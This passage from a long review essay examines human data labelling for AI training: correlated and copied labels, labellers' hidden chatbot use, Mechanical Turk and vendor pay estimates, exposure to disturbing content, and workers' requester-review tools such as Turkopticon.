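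This arrangement keeps most of the advantages of independence. Workers can cooperate to find gaps in the instructions and still label the actual items separately. The requester settles doubtful cases openly, so labellers don't have to guess what will earn approval, as the team in Buenos Aires had to. But if the requester makes a bad decision, all the labellers make the same mistake.

Pradhan and colleagues say that the MicroTalk study found that, for a fixed budget, buying extra labels gave more accurate results than asking for justifications. In the study itself, Drapeau and colleagues report the opposite for their complete system, which was more accurate than voting at a range of budgets. The system saved money by asking for justifications only where they were likely to be useful, so nobody had to write one for easy questions on which everyone agreed.

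Revolt and the search for ambiguous examples were both meant to produce better training data, but the researchers judged them by the accuracy of the labels, not by how well models trained on those labels performed.

### Copied answers and collusion

A worker who copies another worker's answer adds no information. Suppose three of the five people labelling an item belong to a chat group where one member posts answers and the other two copy them. The three always form a majority, so the vote is only as accurate as the member who posts. If each worker's own answers are right 70% of the time, the majority vote is right 84% of the time when all five work independently, but only 70% of the time when the three share answers. The requester pays for five labels in both cases.

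Statistical aggregation can make this worse. The three copiers always form the majority, and each of the two honest labellers agrees with them only 58% of the time, when both answers are right or both are wrong. Dawid and Skene's procedure would therefore rate the copiers as almost perfect and largely ignore the honest labellers, whose labels could have exposed a mistake.

Copying doesn't require an intention to influence the model, unlike the coordinated steering discussed in the previous section. Workers may copy to finish sooner or to avoid having their work rejected. The Venezuelan workers who shared guides to the majority's answers were trying to avoid rejection.

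Workers can also share the answers to hidden check questions, which lets them pass every test while clicking at random on everything else. Drapeau and colleagues mention cheats who built programs to look up known check questions in a database. Requesters responded by automatically generating an endless supply of new ones.

The trade in accounts creates another form of hidden copying. If one person works through several accounts, a requester may unknowingly collect several labels for the same item from that person. Gray and colleagues found workers using other people's accounts, though they don't report anyone labelling the same item twice. It is unknown how many labels come from copying of any kind. The evidence on communication shows that workers were able to copy each other's labels, and the payment rules sometimes gave them a reason to.

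Some defences follow from the formula for correlated labels. A requester can assign each item to workers who joined at different times, came from different countries or found the task in different ways, because Yin and colleagues found more links between workers with similar locations and experience. The requester can also look for pairs of workers who give the same wrong answers more often than the difficulty of the items would explain. Matching right answers are little evidence of communication, since careful workers also reach them independently.

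### Convergence on a shared mistake

Honest discussion can also lead a group to the wrong answer. A confident first comment may sway the others, particularly if the person who wrote it has a large audience. Yin and colleagues found such audiences on the Reddit forum for Mechanical Turk, where a few workers were each linked to many people who were not linked to one another. Those workers mostly shared news of good tasks, but a mistaken tip about how to answer one would spread the same way.

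The best evidence comes from outside labelling. *The paradox of interaction* examined eight years of records covering 1,971 online crowds with 269,871 participants. Crowds made worse collective judgments when communication was centralised around a few people. Crowds whose members had more shared experience of the task did better, and centralised communication harmed them less. The study was observational, so other differences between the crowds may have contributed to these results.

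Two-person discussions partly avoid this problem, because each worker can influence only one other person at a time. An error that starts in one pair also stays there, and other pairs can outvote it. Ho and Yin acknowledge that they tested only pairs, and that larger groups may suffer from groupthink or from members who leave the effort to others.

### Losing disagreement that matters

All the successful experiments used questions with right or wrong answers. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) criticise earlier work on discussion between labellers for assuming that people can resolve every disagreement. On questions of taste or offence, a discussion that ends in agreement may remove the information the requester wanted.

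Suppose 60% of labellers prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, and the developer puts them in random pairs. In 36% of pairs both partners initially prefer the blunt answer, in 16% both prefer the gentle one, and in 48% they disagree. If every disagreeing pair talks until it agrees, and two-thirds of these pairs settle on the majority view, 68% of the final labels will favour the blunt answer. A reward model trained on those labels would learn a score gap of 0.75 between the two answers, compared with 0.41 without discussion, even though the labellers' initial preferences were the same in both cases.

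Even if each side won half the arguments, leaving the overall split at 60–40, the labels would mislead anyone who treated them as independent. Both members of each pair would give the same answer after the discussion, so 1,000 labels would provide only as much evidence about the population as 500 independent ones. The labels also wouldn't show that almost half the pairs had initially disagreed.

Developers can avoid most of this loss by storing the answers that workers gave before they talked to each other. Ho and Yin's procedure already collects answers from before and after the discussion. Developers can train on the later answers to factual questions, but for preferences the earlier answers are a better record of what people thought, and the later ones show how easily arguments changed their minds. Coyne's objection to Anthropic's chat channel for hard cases would matter less if workers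 had recorded an opinion before using the channel.

### Chatbots as a hidden common source

Labellers who have never met can still copy from the same source if they all use a chatbot. The best-known estimate of how many use one comes from Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, who asked Mechanical Turk workers in 2023 to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the summaries and records of the workers' typing that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a large language model. The sample was small, and summarising is the kind of tedious writing task that people would like to hand over, so the figure is not an estimate for labelling in general.

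In a later and larger study of summarising, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated the rate of chatbot use at about 30% when workers had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved the rate. Summaries written with a model's help were good but more alike. Both studies predate the chatbots people use now. They also measured chatbot use in writing, where it leaves traces that it would not leave in a click on "answer A".

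If each labeller independently uses the same chatbot on a fraction *s* of items, and the chatbot is as accurate as a person and always gives the same answer to the same question, the correlation *r* between two labellers' errors is *s*². They share an error through the chatbot only when both have used it. When *s* rises from 0.33 to 0.46, *r* rises from 0.11 to 0.21, and the number of independent labels that five labels are equivalent to falls from 3.5 to 2.7.

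When a chatbot is more accurate than the labellers, using it can improve the accuracy of the small panels that requesters usually buy while limiting the accuracy of larger ones. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and each labeller uses it on 40% of items. The majority of five labels is then right about 90% of the time, compared with 84% if everyone had worked alone. With 101 labels, the majority would still be right only about 90% of the time, whereas the majority of 101 people working alone would almost always be right.

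The mistakes that remain are mostly the chatbot's, and they recur wherever similar items appear. A model trained on these labels may learn the mistakes, and human checkers who use the same chatbot may not notice them. The problem is more basic for preference labels, because the developer is paying to learn what people like and may be getting another model's choices instead. Some public preference datasets openly acknowledge using AI judges, but a labeller's private use of a chatbot leaves no record.

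Hidden questions offer little protection against workers who use chatbots. A good chatbot would probably get nearly all of Liu and colleagues' disguised questions right, since a reward model could already predict the answers. Unusually high agreement between strangers, especially on items that used to divide people, is a better sign that their answers share a source, though clearer instructions could also raise agreement.

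### Better labels and better models

None of the experiments on pairs, arguments or collaborative searches described here tested whether labels from workers who communicated produce better models than labels from workers who didn't. The claim that communication improves training data is therefore based only on the accuracy of the labels.

More accurate labels do not guarantee a better model for the same money. In Ho and Yin's experiment, a worker spent about 16 seconds labelling a dog alone. A discussed label took about 21 seconds plus up to two minutes of conversation, so the same working time could have produced as many as eight solo labels. If the mistakes in those labels were random, a model trained on eight times as many photographs might well perform better.

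If most workers mislabelled the same kinds of dog, however, the extra photographs would repeat the mistake and the model would learn it. The voting results suggest that many of the errors were shared, since the majority was still wrong about a fifth of the photographs however many people voted. Discussion seems most useful for items like these. Ho and Yin's method records each person's answer before and after the conversation, so a researcher could train one model on each set of answers and compare both with a third trained on a larger number of solo labels.

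## What are labellers paid and exposed to, and does this change their labels?

Labellers who badly need the money have a reason to hurry, and someone who has spent the morning reading messages about suicide may judge a chatbot's sympathy differently in the afternoon. If many people work under the same conditions, these effects could shift their labels in the same direction. There is far more evidence about labellers' working conditions than about how those conditions affect their labels.

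### Counting an hour's work

The price of a task is a poor guide to a worker's hourly earnings. Someone who finishes 40 tasks an hour at $0.20 each appears to earn $8.00 an hour. If requesters reject 5% of the tasks, that falls to $7.60. If the worker also spends 15 minutes looking for tasks for every hour of labelling, they earn that $7.60 over 75 minutes, which is $6.08 an hour.

Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, calculated hourly earnings from logs instead of workers' recollections. A browser extension that 2,676 workers had chosen to install recorded when they accepted, submitted or returned 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. Workers often accepted several tasks at once to stop others from taking them, so adding up the time on each task counts some minutes twice. The researchers therefore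 made a second calculation that merged overlapping tasks, and a third that also counted gaps of up to about a minute between tasks. The table shows the results in dollars per hour.

| Time counted | Median worker | Mean of workers | Median task or stretch of work | Mean of tasks or stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 1.77 | 3.13 | 2.54 | 5.66 |
| Overlapping tasks merged | 2.11 | 3.48 | 3.18 | 6.19 |
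| Merged, with short gaps | 1.99 | 3.32 | 1.77 | 4.80 |

By every method the typical worker made about $2 an hour. Only 4.2% averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

Rejections contributed little to the low hourly rate, since requesters rejected 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the extension recorded. Returned tasks, which earn nothing, took up almost a third of the logged time when each task is counted separately. That probably overstates the loss, because merging overlapping time removes about as many hours as the returned tasks took up, and some of those tasks may have been waiting in a queue while the worker did others. Counting the short gaps between tasks added about 5% to the merged total. None of the three methods counts longer searches for work, so the true hourly rate may have been even lower.

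The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but a few requesters posted very large batches at much lower rates, including one that posted 405,709 of the recorded tasks. Transcribing data and images typically paid little more than $1 an hour. Rating and categorising tasks paid a median of $8.94 an hour, so some labellers earned much more than the overall figure suggests, although about two-thirds of these tasks were video evaluations.

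### Why one estimate is $2 and another is $7

Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, used records of more than 26 million completed assignments to estimate a mean wage of $6.85 an hour in late 2019, and called the $2 figure an outlier. All the researchers worked for CloudResearch, which had a commercial interest in the platform's reputation. Hara's team had a connection to the workers through one member, Kristy Milland, who came from their forum, Turker Nation.

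Much of the gap comes from the choice of average. Suppose a worker does a ten-second task for five cents, a rate of $18 an hour, and then a ten-minute task for 25 cents, a rate of $1.50 an hour. The mean of the two rates is $9.75 an hour, but the worker has earned 30 cents in ten minutes and ten seconds, or $1.77 an hour.

CloudResearch's estimate is a task-level mean, while Hara and colleagues' $2 is a worker-level median. The estimates are close when roughly the same statistic is used. Hara and colleagues' task-level mean is $5.66, and CloudResearch's is $5.48 for the second half of 2015.

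Moss and colleagues defend the mean with the example of a worker who does nine $1 tasks and one $20 task. The median is $1 per task, but the worker earned an average of $2.90 per task. This is a good argument against using the median task. It does not justify averaging hourly rates across tasks of different lengths, because a few seconds of well-paid work then count as much as half an hour of badly paid work. Dividing total pay by total time avoids both problems. In Hara and colleagues' logs, workers earned about $256,000 in about 98,400 hours, with overlaps merged, or $2.60 an hour.

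Some of the difference is real, because CloudResearch's mean rose by 25% between 2015 and 2019, and its records cover studies that researchers posted, without the huge transcription batches that dominated the other logs. Its method also leaves out time between tasks. The $6.85 is what an average research task offered in 2019, while $2.60 is closer to what workers earned per hour on the platform around 2016.

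### Pay in 2025 and 2026

Most current evidence comes from unions, advocacy groups and journalists, since vendors publish little. The largest recent survey of US labellers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, 160 people who train, test or moderate AI systems answered the survey, and 15 of them gave interviews. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI.

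Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The median hourly wage was $14.60 for part-time employees and about $21 for both full-time employees and independent contractors. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. For someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the hourly rate to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76.

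The union and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and networks of workers, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The survey is better evidence that these problems occur at many vendors than it is of how common they are.

Labellers in poorer countries often earn much less. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Kenyan labellers often make a few dollars a day. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* cites a 2025 report in which Filipino workers labelling data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI said they made less than the legal minimum wage.

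Silva also identified at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin that scores platforms on their treatment of workers, had rated four of these suppliers, all below five out of ten. Two guaranteed the minimum wage and none guaranteed a living wage.

The companies dispute some of this. Appen told Silva that it had since introduced rates that give all its workers at least the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas" and said its safeguards ensured earnings at or above the local minimum. Four ratings out of 30 suppliers are too few to establish what is normal in the industry, but they show that large clients have bought labels from companies without a guaranteed minimum wage.

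At the other end of the market, recruiters offer some lawyers $400 an hour. A single average pay figure for "AI trainers" would combine these specialists with people who earn less than $40 a week.

### Unpaid training and lost work

Labellers often have to learn new instructions before they can earn anything from a task. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, says that workers mostly train themselves, in their own time and at their own expense. The same article cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platform and were not paid for 7.8 of them. At that ratio, an advertised $6 an hour comes to about $4.

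Chinese platforms often pay labellers only after checking that their work meets a preset standard, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. A labeller can therefore spend hours on tasks and receive nothing.

Work can also stop without notice. Kenyan labellers told AFP that Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 without paying what it owed them. Its parent company acknowledged reducing its presence in Kenya. Another labeller told AFP that an employer had failed to pay about $900 for three months' work after updating its payroll software.

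Labellers sometimes lose work because of a client's decision. After Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google and other customers ended their contracts with Scale. Silva reports that a month later Scale AI announced cuts affecting 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. When a contract is lost, labellers who work by the task may see only an empty task list.

### Secrecy agreements

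The labeller who lost $900 could not name the company to AFP because of a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements protect clients' unreleased products, but they also hide disputes over pay and injuries. According to Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), the agreements routinely prevent workers from reporting harm or seeking a remedy.

Clients sometimes check vendors' secrecy more carefully than their working conditions. Amazon's cloud marketplace recommends labelling vendors to its customers. Silva found that Amazon screens these vendors for security and checks whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but found no sign that it checks how the vendors treat workers.

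Secrecy also makes it harder to study whether conditions affect labels. A researcher would want to know what each person had labelled earlier that day, how long they had worked and how much they were paid. Vendors may have these records, but public datasets rarely include them.

### Disturbing material

Some labellers have to look at violence, abuse or sexual material so that a model can learn to recognise it. Koebler interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who spent eight hours a day labelling every frame of pornographic videos. Asia then worked a second job posing as "AI" companions, exchanging sexual messages with strangers as whatever character the software assigned. After months of this he had insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder and sexual difficulties that damaged his marriage.

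Moss and colleagues surveyed 2,068 US Mechanical Turk workers in March 2020. The median respondent said that 1% of tasks contained disturbing content, but the mean was 6.8%, which suggests that a minority saw a great deal of it. The survey covered a general marketplace where many tasks were academic questionnaires, so it is weak evidence about teams that moderate violent videos all day.

Whether workers are warned about sensitive content often depends on who designs the task. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who had designed crowd tasks with such content, 16 of them in industry, and found no shared standard. One designer assumed regular internet users would already be used to the material, while another calibrated the content with colleagues. Some wrote explicit warnings, and others thought a keyword like "toxicity" was enough.

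Designers also struggled to find out whether they had harmed anyone. One learned that a task had given a worker PTSD when the worker messaged them. Another said their platform showed its feedback form only at the end of a task, so people who quit because the material upset them never saw it. A third had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their complaints. Workers on one designer's tasks could leave at any time, but lost their pay if they did.

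### Why people choose the work

Many labellers value being able to work from home and choose their hours. In a December 2019 survey of 2,026 US Mechanical Turk workers, Moss and colleagues found that 95% gave working from home as a reason for using the site and 91% gave flexible hours. More than half regarded it as paid leisure, and only 7.5% as a full-time job. Respondents said another job would have to pay a median of $20 an hour, and a mean of $26, for them to give up Mechanical Turk. This was several times what they could expect to earn there.

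These answers suggest that not everyone on the platform was there out of desperation, although 65% of respondents said they were underpaid. The survey sampled workers, but the most active workers produce a disproportionate share of the labels, and about a third of the population it represented had completed fewer than 100 tasks.

Flexibility matters most to people who can't easily work elsewhere. In the 2025 survey by the union and TechEquity, 34% of respondents reported a disability. One contractor on Google projects had moved to online work after catching COVID three times in an on-campus job. Moss and colleagues argue that Mechanical Turk did not attract a disproportionate number of disabled people. They compare the roughly 15% of their respondents who said health constraints made it hard to work elsewhere with the 26% of Americans who have a disability. Those figures measure different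 things, since many people with a disability have no trouble finding a job.

Low pay can be a fair exchange for freedom if workers have that freedom. A labeller who must wait at a computer for eight unpaid hours a week in case a task appears loses some of it, as well as pay.

### Does higher pay buy better labels?

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts varied what Mechanical Turk workers earned for sorting traffic-camera images into order and for solving word puzzles. People did more work when the pay was higher, but the work was no better. Those who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they did not feel better rewarded. However, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

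In later experiments, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015, *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*) offered Mechanical Turk workers bonuses for good work. The bonuses improved quality when they were large enough to notice and extra effort could improve the result, as in proofreading, but they made no difference on other tasks.

This distinction should also apply to labels. A worker who spends twice as long reading an abstract may find a disease name they had missed, but a second look at a clear photograph of a dog won't improve its label. The effect of pay on preference labels is harder to predict. More time may help someone notice a factual mistake in a chatbot's answer, but won't necessarily change which tone they prefer.

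Pay per task also means that workers who take more care over each task earn less per hour. At $0.20 a task, a worker who takes 90 seconds earns $8 an hour, and one who takes two minutes earns $6. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush unless the employer sets a time limit. In the union and TechEquity's survey, more than half of the workers who had an expected time per task said that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said that they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. These answers show that workers expected to make mistakes, but nobody checked their labels to see how many they made.

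Pay may have its largest effect by changing who does the work. An experiment that varies pay only among people who have already accepted a task can't detect this. A vendor offering $400 an hour is paying for legal knowledge that a worker paid $15 an hour is unlikely to have, however hard they try. Neither Mason and Watts nor Ho and colleagues trained models on the results, so their experiments don't show how much any gain in quality would be worth to a developer.

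### Fatigue and distress

Fatigue could bias the labels if tired labellers fall back on the same shortcut. If they picked the longer answer without thinking in a tenth of comparisons, and chose long and short answers equally often in the rest, long answers would win 55% of the time.

Distress could produce a more specific bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that people under prolonged strain may come to prefer chatbot answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation before any advice. Suppose that labellers normally prefer the more validating of two answers with probability *p*₀, that a fraction *f* of the labels come from people under strain, and that strain adds *δ* to the probability. The share of labels in favour of the validating answer is then

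$$\bar p=p_0+f\delta.$$

If *p*₀ is 0.5, *f* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.15, the validating answer wins 53% of the time instead of 50%. The reward model learns a score gap of about 0.12. If the penalty β from the discussion of "delve" is 0.1, ideal training would make the chatbot 3.3 times as likely to choose that answer over the other. Aggregating the labels does not remove this shift, even if each labeller's strain is independent. Shared conditions would also make the labels less informative. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent labellers.

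Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit method but report no measurements of labellers. The values above are assumptions, and the evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, where people look for violence and abuse. Ranking chatbot answers may be much less distressing. However, some prompts concern suicide or violence, and a vendor might move people between the two kinds of work.

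The paper's most direct prediction is that a labeller's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires each labeller's history, which only companies have. Outsiders could test some of the other predictions by comparing chatbots' answers to distressed and neutral prompts. A chatbot that is especially validating towards distressed users would fit the hypothesis, but the paper acknowledges that a company might have designed it to behave that way. The comparison can therefore show that a model has the predicted style, but not that strained labellers caused it.

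A vendor could get better evidence from an ordinary project by randomising the order of the work. Half the labellers would compare answers to everyday questions before a batch of distressing prompts, and the other half afterwards. If the two groups chose differently on the everyday questions, the distressing material would be the likely reason.

In the interviews with task designers, one designer who had failed to warn workers adequately noticed that more answers were short and vague. This could mean that upset workers put in less effort, but the designer had no comparison group and was describing written answers, not choices between labels.

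Warnings may change the labels. Several designers feared that a warning would influence people's judgments or deter those they most wanted to hear from, and one switched off a platform's filter for sensitive content to reach people who would react strongly. Suppose a third of workers find abuse distressing and mark 80% of borderline comments as toxic, while the rest mark 50%, for an overall rate of 60%. If a warning leads everyone in the first group to decline the task, the rate drops to 50%, and a classifier trained on those labels will let more abuse through. A requester can warn people, offer support and breaks to those who accept, and record how many decline, which would be better than hiding the danger from workers.

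### Do workers give the answer they think is expected?

Labellers who fear having their work rejected may give the answer they think the requester wants instead of the one they believe, and workers have described doing this. The Venezuelan labellers who shared guides to the majority's answers did so to protect their accounts, and the team in Buenos Aires tried to guess which vehicle categories its client would value.

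A low rate of rejection is consistent with the claim, because rejections would be rare if workers had learned to avoid them. Requesters rejected only 0.6% of the tasks in Hara and colleagues' logs, and the median worker in Moss and colleagues' second survey reported 1%. Even rare rejections can threaten a worker's access to tasks. Someone whose requesters reject 1% of their work has an approval rate of 99%, right at the strictest of the common filters. Respondents considered about a third of their rejections unfair, so good work did not always prevent them.

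Labellers can have a strong incentive to guess the majority answer when a requester pays only those who give it. Suppose five people judge whether a comment is abusive. One thinks it is, but expects each of the other four to have only a 40% chance of agreeing. An honest answer will be in the majority if at least two of the others agree, which happens 52% of the time. Answering "not abusive" raises the chance of payment to 82%. On a $0.20 task, the honest answer therefore earns about six cents less on average.

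Fear of rejection might make workers less honest about subjective questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, but it can make them more careful about factual ones, such as whether a photograph shows a husky, where the answer the requester expects is usually correct. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues suggest that workers who receive a flat fee already behave as if their pay depended on quality, because they believe that bad work may go unpaid. This could explain why an explicit bonus sometimes doesn't improve their work.

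No experiment described here varied the threat of rejection while keeping the task and the pay the same, so the size of the effect is unknown. It could matter for preference labels even if it changed only some labellers' answers. If 40% of labellers preferred a gentle answer to a blunt one and half of them hid this to match the majority, the blunt answer would win 80% of comparisons instead of 60%. The reward model's score gap between the two answers would grow from 0.41 to 1.39, and the labellers would look unusually consistent to the developer.

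Workers can also protect themselves by returning a doubtful task without labelling it, and Hara and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why requesters rejected so little work. If the workers with the most to lose from a rejection avoid ambiguous items, those items go to workers who are less careful about their records or more confident of guessing what the requester wants.

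## How did workers' tools for monitoring requesters work, and did they change anything?

In Mechanical Turk's first decade, requesters could filter workers by approval rate, but workers could see very little about requesters before starting a task. The task list showed the requester's name, a short description, the pay, the time allowed and the number of tasks available, but not how often the requester rejected work, how soon they paid or how long the task really took. Amazon had complete records of rejections, and at least one worker asked it to publish them, but Silberman and Irani report that it hadn't done so by 2016.

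This also hurt honest requesters. Silberman and Irani quote the computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis, who argued in 2010 that dishonest requesters led good workers to avoid all new requesters, so honest new ones got poor work, concluded that the site was useless and left.

Turkopticon, the best-known tool for monitoring requesters, put workers' warnings about requesters in the task list. Workers already warned each other on forums, but searching a forum before every four-cent task was impractical.

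### How Turkopticon worked

Turkopticon began with a paid task that Lilly Irani, a graduate student in California, posted in 2008, asking what a bill of rights for Mechanical Turk workers should contain. Irani and a fellow student, Six Silberman, report in *Turkopticon* (2013) that 35 of the 67 respondents said requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. The two students built a site for reviewing requesters in 48 hours as a class project and launched it in January 2009. They named it after the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Silberman writes in *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work* (2015) that they hoped Amazon would see how easy the site was to build and make its own version.

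The first reviews came from workers paid by Lukas Biewald, whose company, Dolores Labs, was itself a large requester. They rated 53 prolific requesters in 223 reviews. Biewald wanted a more open market and considered Dolores Labs one of the better requesters. By 2016 the company, renamed CrowdFlower, had more low ratings than any other requester on the site.

To see the reviews, workers installed a browser extension. On each Mechanical Turk page they opened, the extension looked for links containing a requester's identification number and put a small button beside the requester's name. Hovering over the button opened a box with the requester's average scores, the number of reviews, and links to read them or add another. The button appeared in the task list and on the pages where workers checked whether they had been paid.

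The review form asked for scores from 1 to 5 in four categories:

- **Communicativity:** how responsive the requester had been to questions or concerns
- **Generosity:** how well the requester paid for the time a task took
- **Fairness:** how fairly the requester approved or rejected work
- **Promptness:** how quickly the requester approved work and paid

Reviewers left a category blank if it didn't apply, and had to write a comment. The founders kept the four scores separate because workers wanted different things from a requester. Some reviewers posted a warning as soon as they found a fault in a task, and many updated their reviews after the requester approved or rejected the work, up to 30 days later.

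The site partly hid reviewers' email addresses to protect reviewers from retaliation, but let readers see everything a reviewer had posted so they could judge that person's credibility. For two years nobody moderated the reviews. The founders then recruited moderators from the most prolific reviewers, after giving workers on a forum a week to object. Under the rules in Turkopticon's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014), two flags, at least one from a moderator, hid a review and removed its scores from the averages. Requesters could reply to a review but could not have it deleted. Reviewers couldn't delete their own reviews either, so that nobody would suspect the site of quietly removing criticism for a requester.

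### How many people used it

The site grew quickly. The table's 2013 figures come from *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020), and the others come from the founders.

| Date | Reviews | Requesters reviewed | Reviews per requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 769 | 407 | 1.9 |
| November 2013 | 105,909 | 23,031 | 4.6 |
| January 2015 | 201,000 | 34,000 | 5.9 |
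| January 2016 | 290,000 | 42,000 | 6.9 |

By January 2016, people had created 56,000 accounts and about 35,000 used the extension. In the month to 17 January, only 1,205 people posted reviews, 5,205 in total. In a typical month, most reviewers posted a single review, while one or two people posted more than a hundred. A requester's average score could therefore depend on a few people's opinions, just as a dataset can depend on a few prolific labellers.

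### Disputes, threats and upkeep

Reviewers disagreed about what the scores meant. Irani and Silberman point out that a worker in India might consider $2 an hour generous while an American might not, so an average of their scores didn't correspond to any particular wage. In 2013 one worker complained on Reddit that some reviewers would give top marks to a task that paid $1 for an hour's work. Workers suggested asking for facts instead, such as the payment, the minutes spent and whether the requester had approved the work, so that the extension could calculate an hourly rate. Others worried that a longer form would discourage reviews. The founders drafted a new form in late 2015 but had not introduced it by January 2016. Silberman had earlier blamed the lack of improvements on a shortage of programmers' time.

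Turkopticon also couldn't check that a reviewer had done a task for the requester, or was a worker at all, and some requesters reviewed themselves. Another site for workers, Dynamo, had found a way to link its accounts to Mechanical Turk accounts, but Amazon had disabled the technique by November 2015. Turkopticon's moderators had to rely on clues such as a reviewer's email address and past reviews.

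Some workers used the site to harass requesters. One graduate student had blocked workers, a common way to stop people from answering the same survey twice. Amazon warned workers that several blocks could lead to suspension, so a block frightened people who depended on the income. A worker posted the student's contact details and urged others to complain, and the student received threatening messages, sometimes dozens a day. The founders removed the details after a month of correspondence. They also heard that workers had threatened to post bad reviews unless requesters paid for work both sides knew was bad, and that some of these threats had succeeded.

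Keeping the site running took constant unpaid work. Silberman and Irani write that disagreements drained participants "emotionally and mentally", and Silberman describes giving up on a dispute between a worker and a requester after several long emails. The work also included handling technical emergencies. In 2014, a tiny change by Amazon to the code of its task list made Turkopticon's buttons disappear. Some workers stopped working until the founders fixed the problem, because they no longer knew which requesters to trust.

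Amazon benefited from this work without paying for it. In February 2015 its support staff advised a worker to sign up for Turkopticon, which then depended on volunteers and university resources. Irani and Silberman had acknowledged in 2013 that their tool "sustains and legitimizes" Mechanical Turk by protecting its workers, and that Amazon had not added the safeguards they had hoped for.

### Tools that recorded pay or found tasks

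Some tools avoided arguments about generosity by collecting data automatically. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist and frequent requester, commissioned Crowd-Workers, a browser extension that took data from workers' own account pages. The drawback was that workers had to trust it with those pages. Turkopticon's founders had run into the problem of trust in 2010, when, without consulting workers, they added an economist's code for tracking earnings. Workers objected, and the founders apologised and removed the code. Hara and colleagues later based their wage estimates on this kind of automatically collected data.

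TurkerView, a later review site, used workers' completion times to show what a task paid per hour. Fair Crowd Work, which the German union IG Metall runs with other labour organisations, uses worker surveys to rate whole platforms instead of individual requesters.

Workers also wrote small programs, called scripts, that changed how Mechanical Turk's pages looked in their browsers. HIT Scraper searched many pages of the task list at once, filtered the results and generated forum posts that included each requester's Turkopticon scores. Block Requester hid every task posted by requesters the worker had chosen to avoid. Other scripts showed the delay a requester had set before work was automatically approved, or added up the pay a worker was still waiting for.

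In June 2026 Turkopticon still offered a script that put its buttons on Mechanical Turk's pages, but the script had no use after the platform closed that September. The design would be hard to copy on the vendors' platforms that now dominate the market, because it needs a list of tasks with a requester's name beside each one. The Kenyan labellers on Remotasks saw only code names for their projects, so they could not have looked up a client's reputation. Labellers can still review the vendor itself on general sites such as Glassdoor and Kununu, which IZA, a labour economics institute, lists alongside Turkopticon. But labellers can learn little from a company-wide rating about which projects pay for waiting time, and secrecy agreements may stop them from describing the projects.

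### An experiment with invented reputations

In July 2014 Benson and colleagues tested whether reviews affected how quickly workers took a requester's tasks. They created 36 requester accounts and used fake reviewer accounts to give 12 of them eight to twelve good reviews each and another 12 a similar number of bad ones, all based on real reviews. The last 12 had no reviews.

The accounts took turns posting the same task for an hour at a time over three days. Each type of reputation had 24 of the 72 hours, spread evenly across the day. Workers earned 20 cents for finding the alcoholic drinks on a picture of a grocery receipt and typing their names, quantities and prices. They submitted 1,641 receipts in all. The table compares the rate at which submissions arrived with the rate for the badly reviewed accounts.

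| Reputation | All 72 hours | First 60 hours, adjusted for day and hour | Average seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.05 | 1.84 | 136 |
| None | 1.50 | 1.36 | 113 |
| Bad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 121 |

Requesters with good reputations therefore received work about twice as fast as those with bad ones. The paper's introduction also says that they attracted workers about 50% faster than requesters with no reviews, but the figures in the table imply 37%, or 35% after the adjustment. Over the full 72 hours, only the difference between good and bad reputations is statistically clear.

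The researchers asked 100 other workers how they chose requesters, and 55 mentioned Turkopticon. If those 55% had all avoided the badly reviewed accounts and everyone else had ignored the reviews, the well-reviewed accounts would have received about 2.2 times as many submissions as the badly reviewed ones (1/0.45). The actual result was close to this, which suggests that most Turkopticon users took the scores seriously.

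Benson and colleagues estimate that a badly reviewed requester would have had to pay 59 cents instead of 20 to attract workers as quickly as a well-reviewed one. The figure is rough because they took another study's estimate of how workers respond to pay and extended it in a straight line to nearly triple the pay.

### Faster work, but not better work

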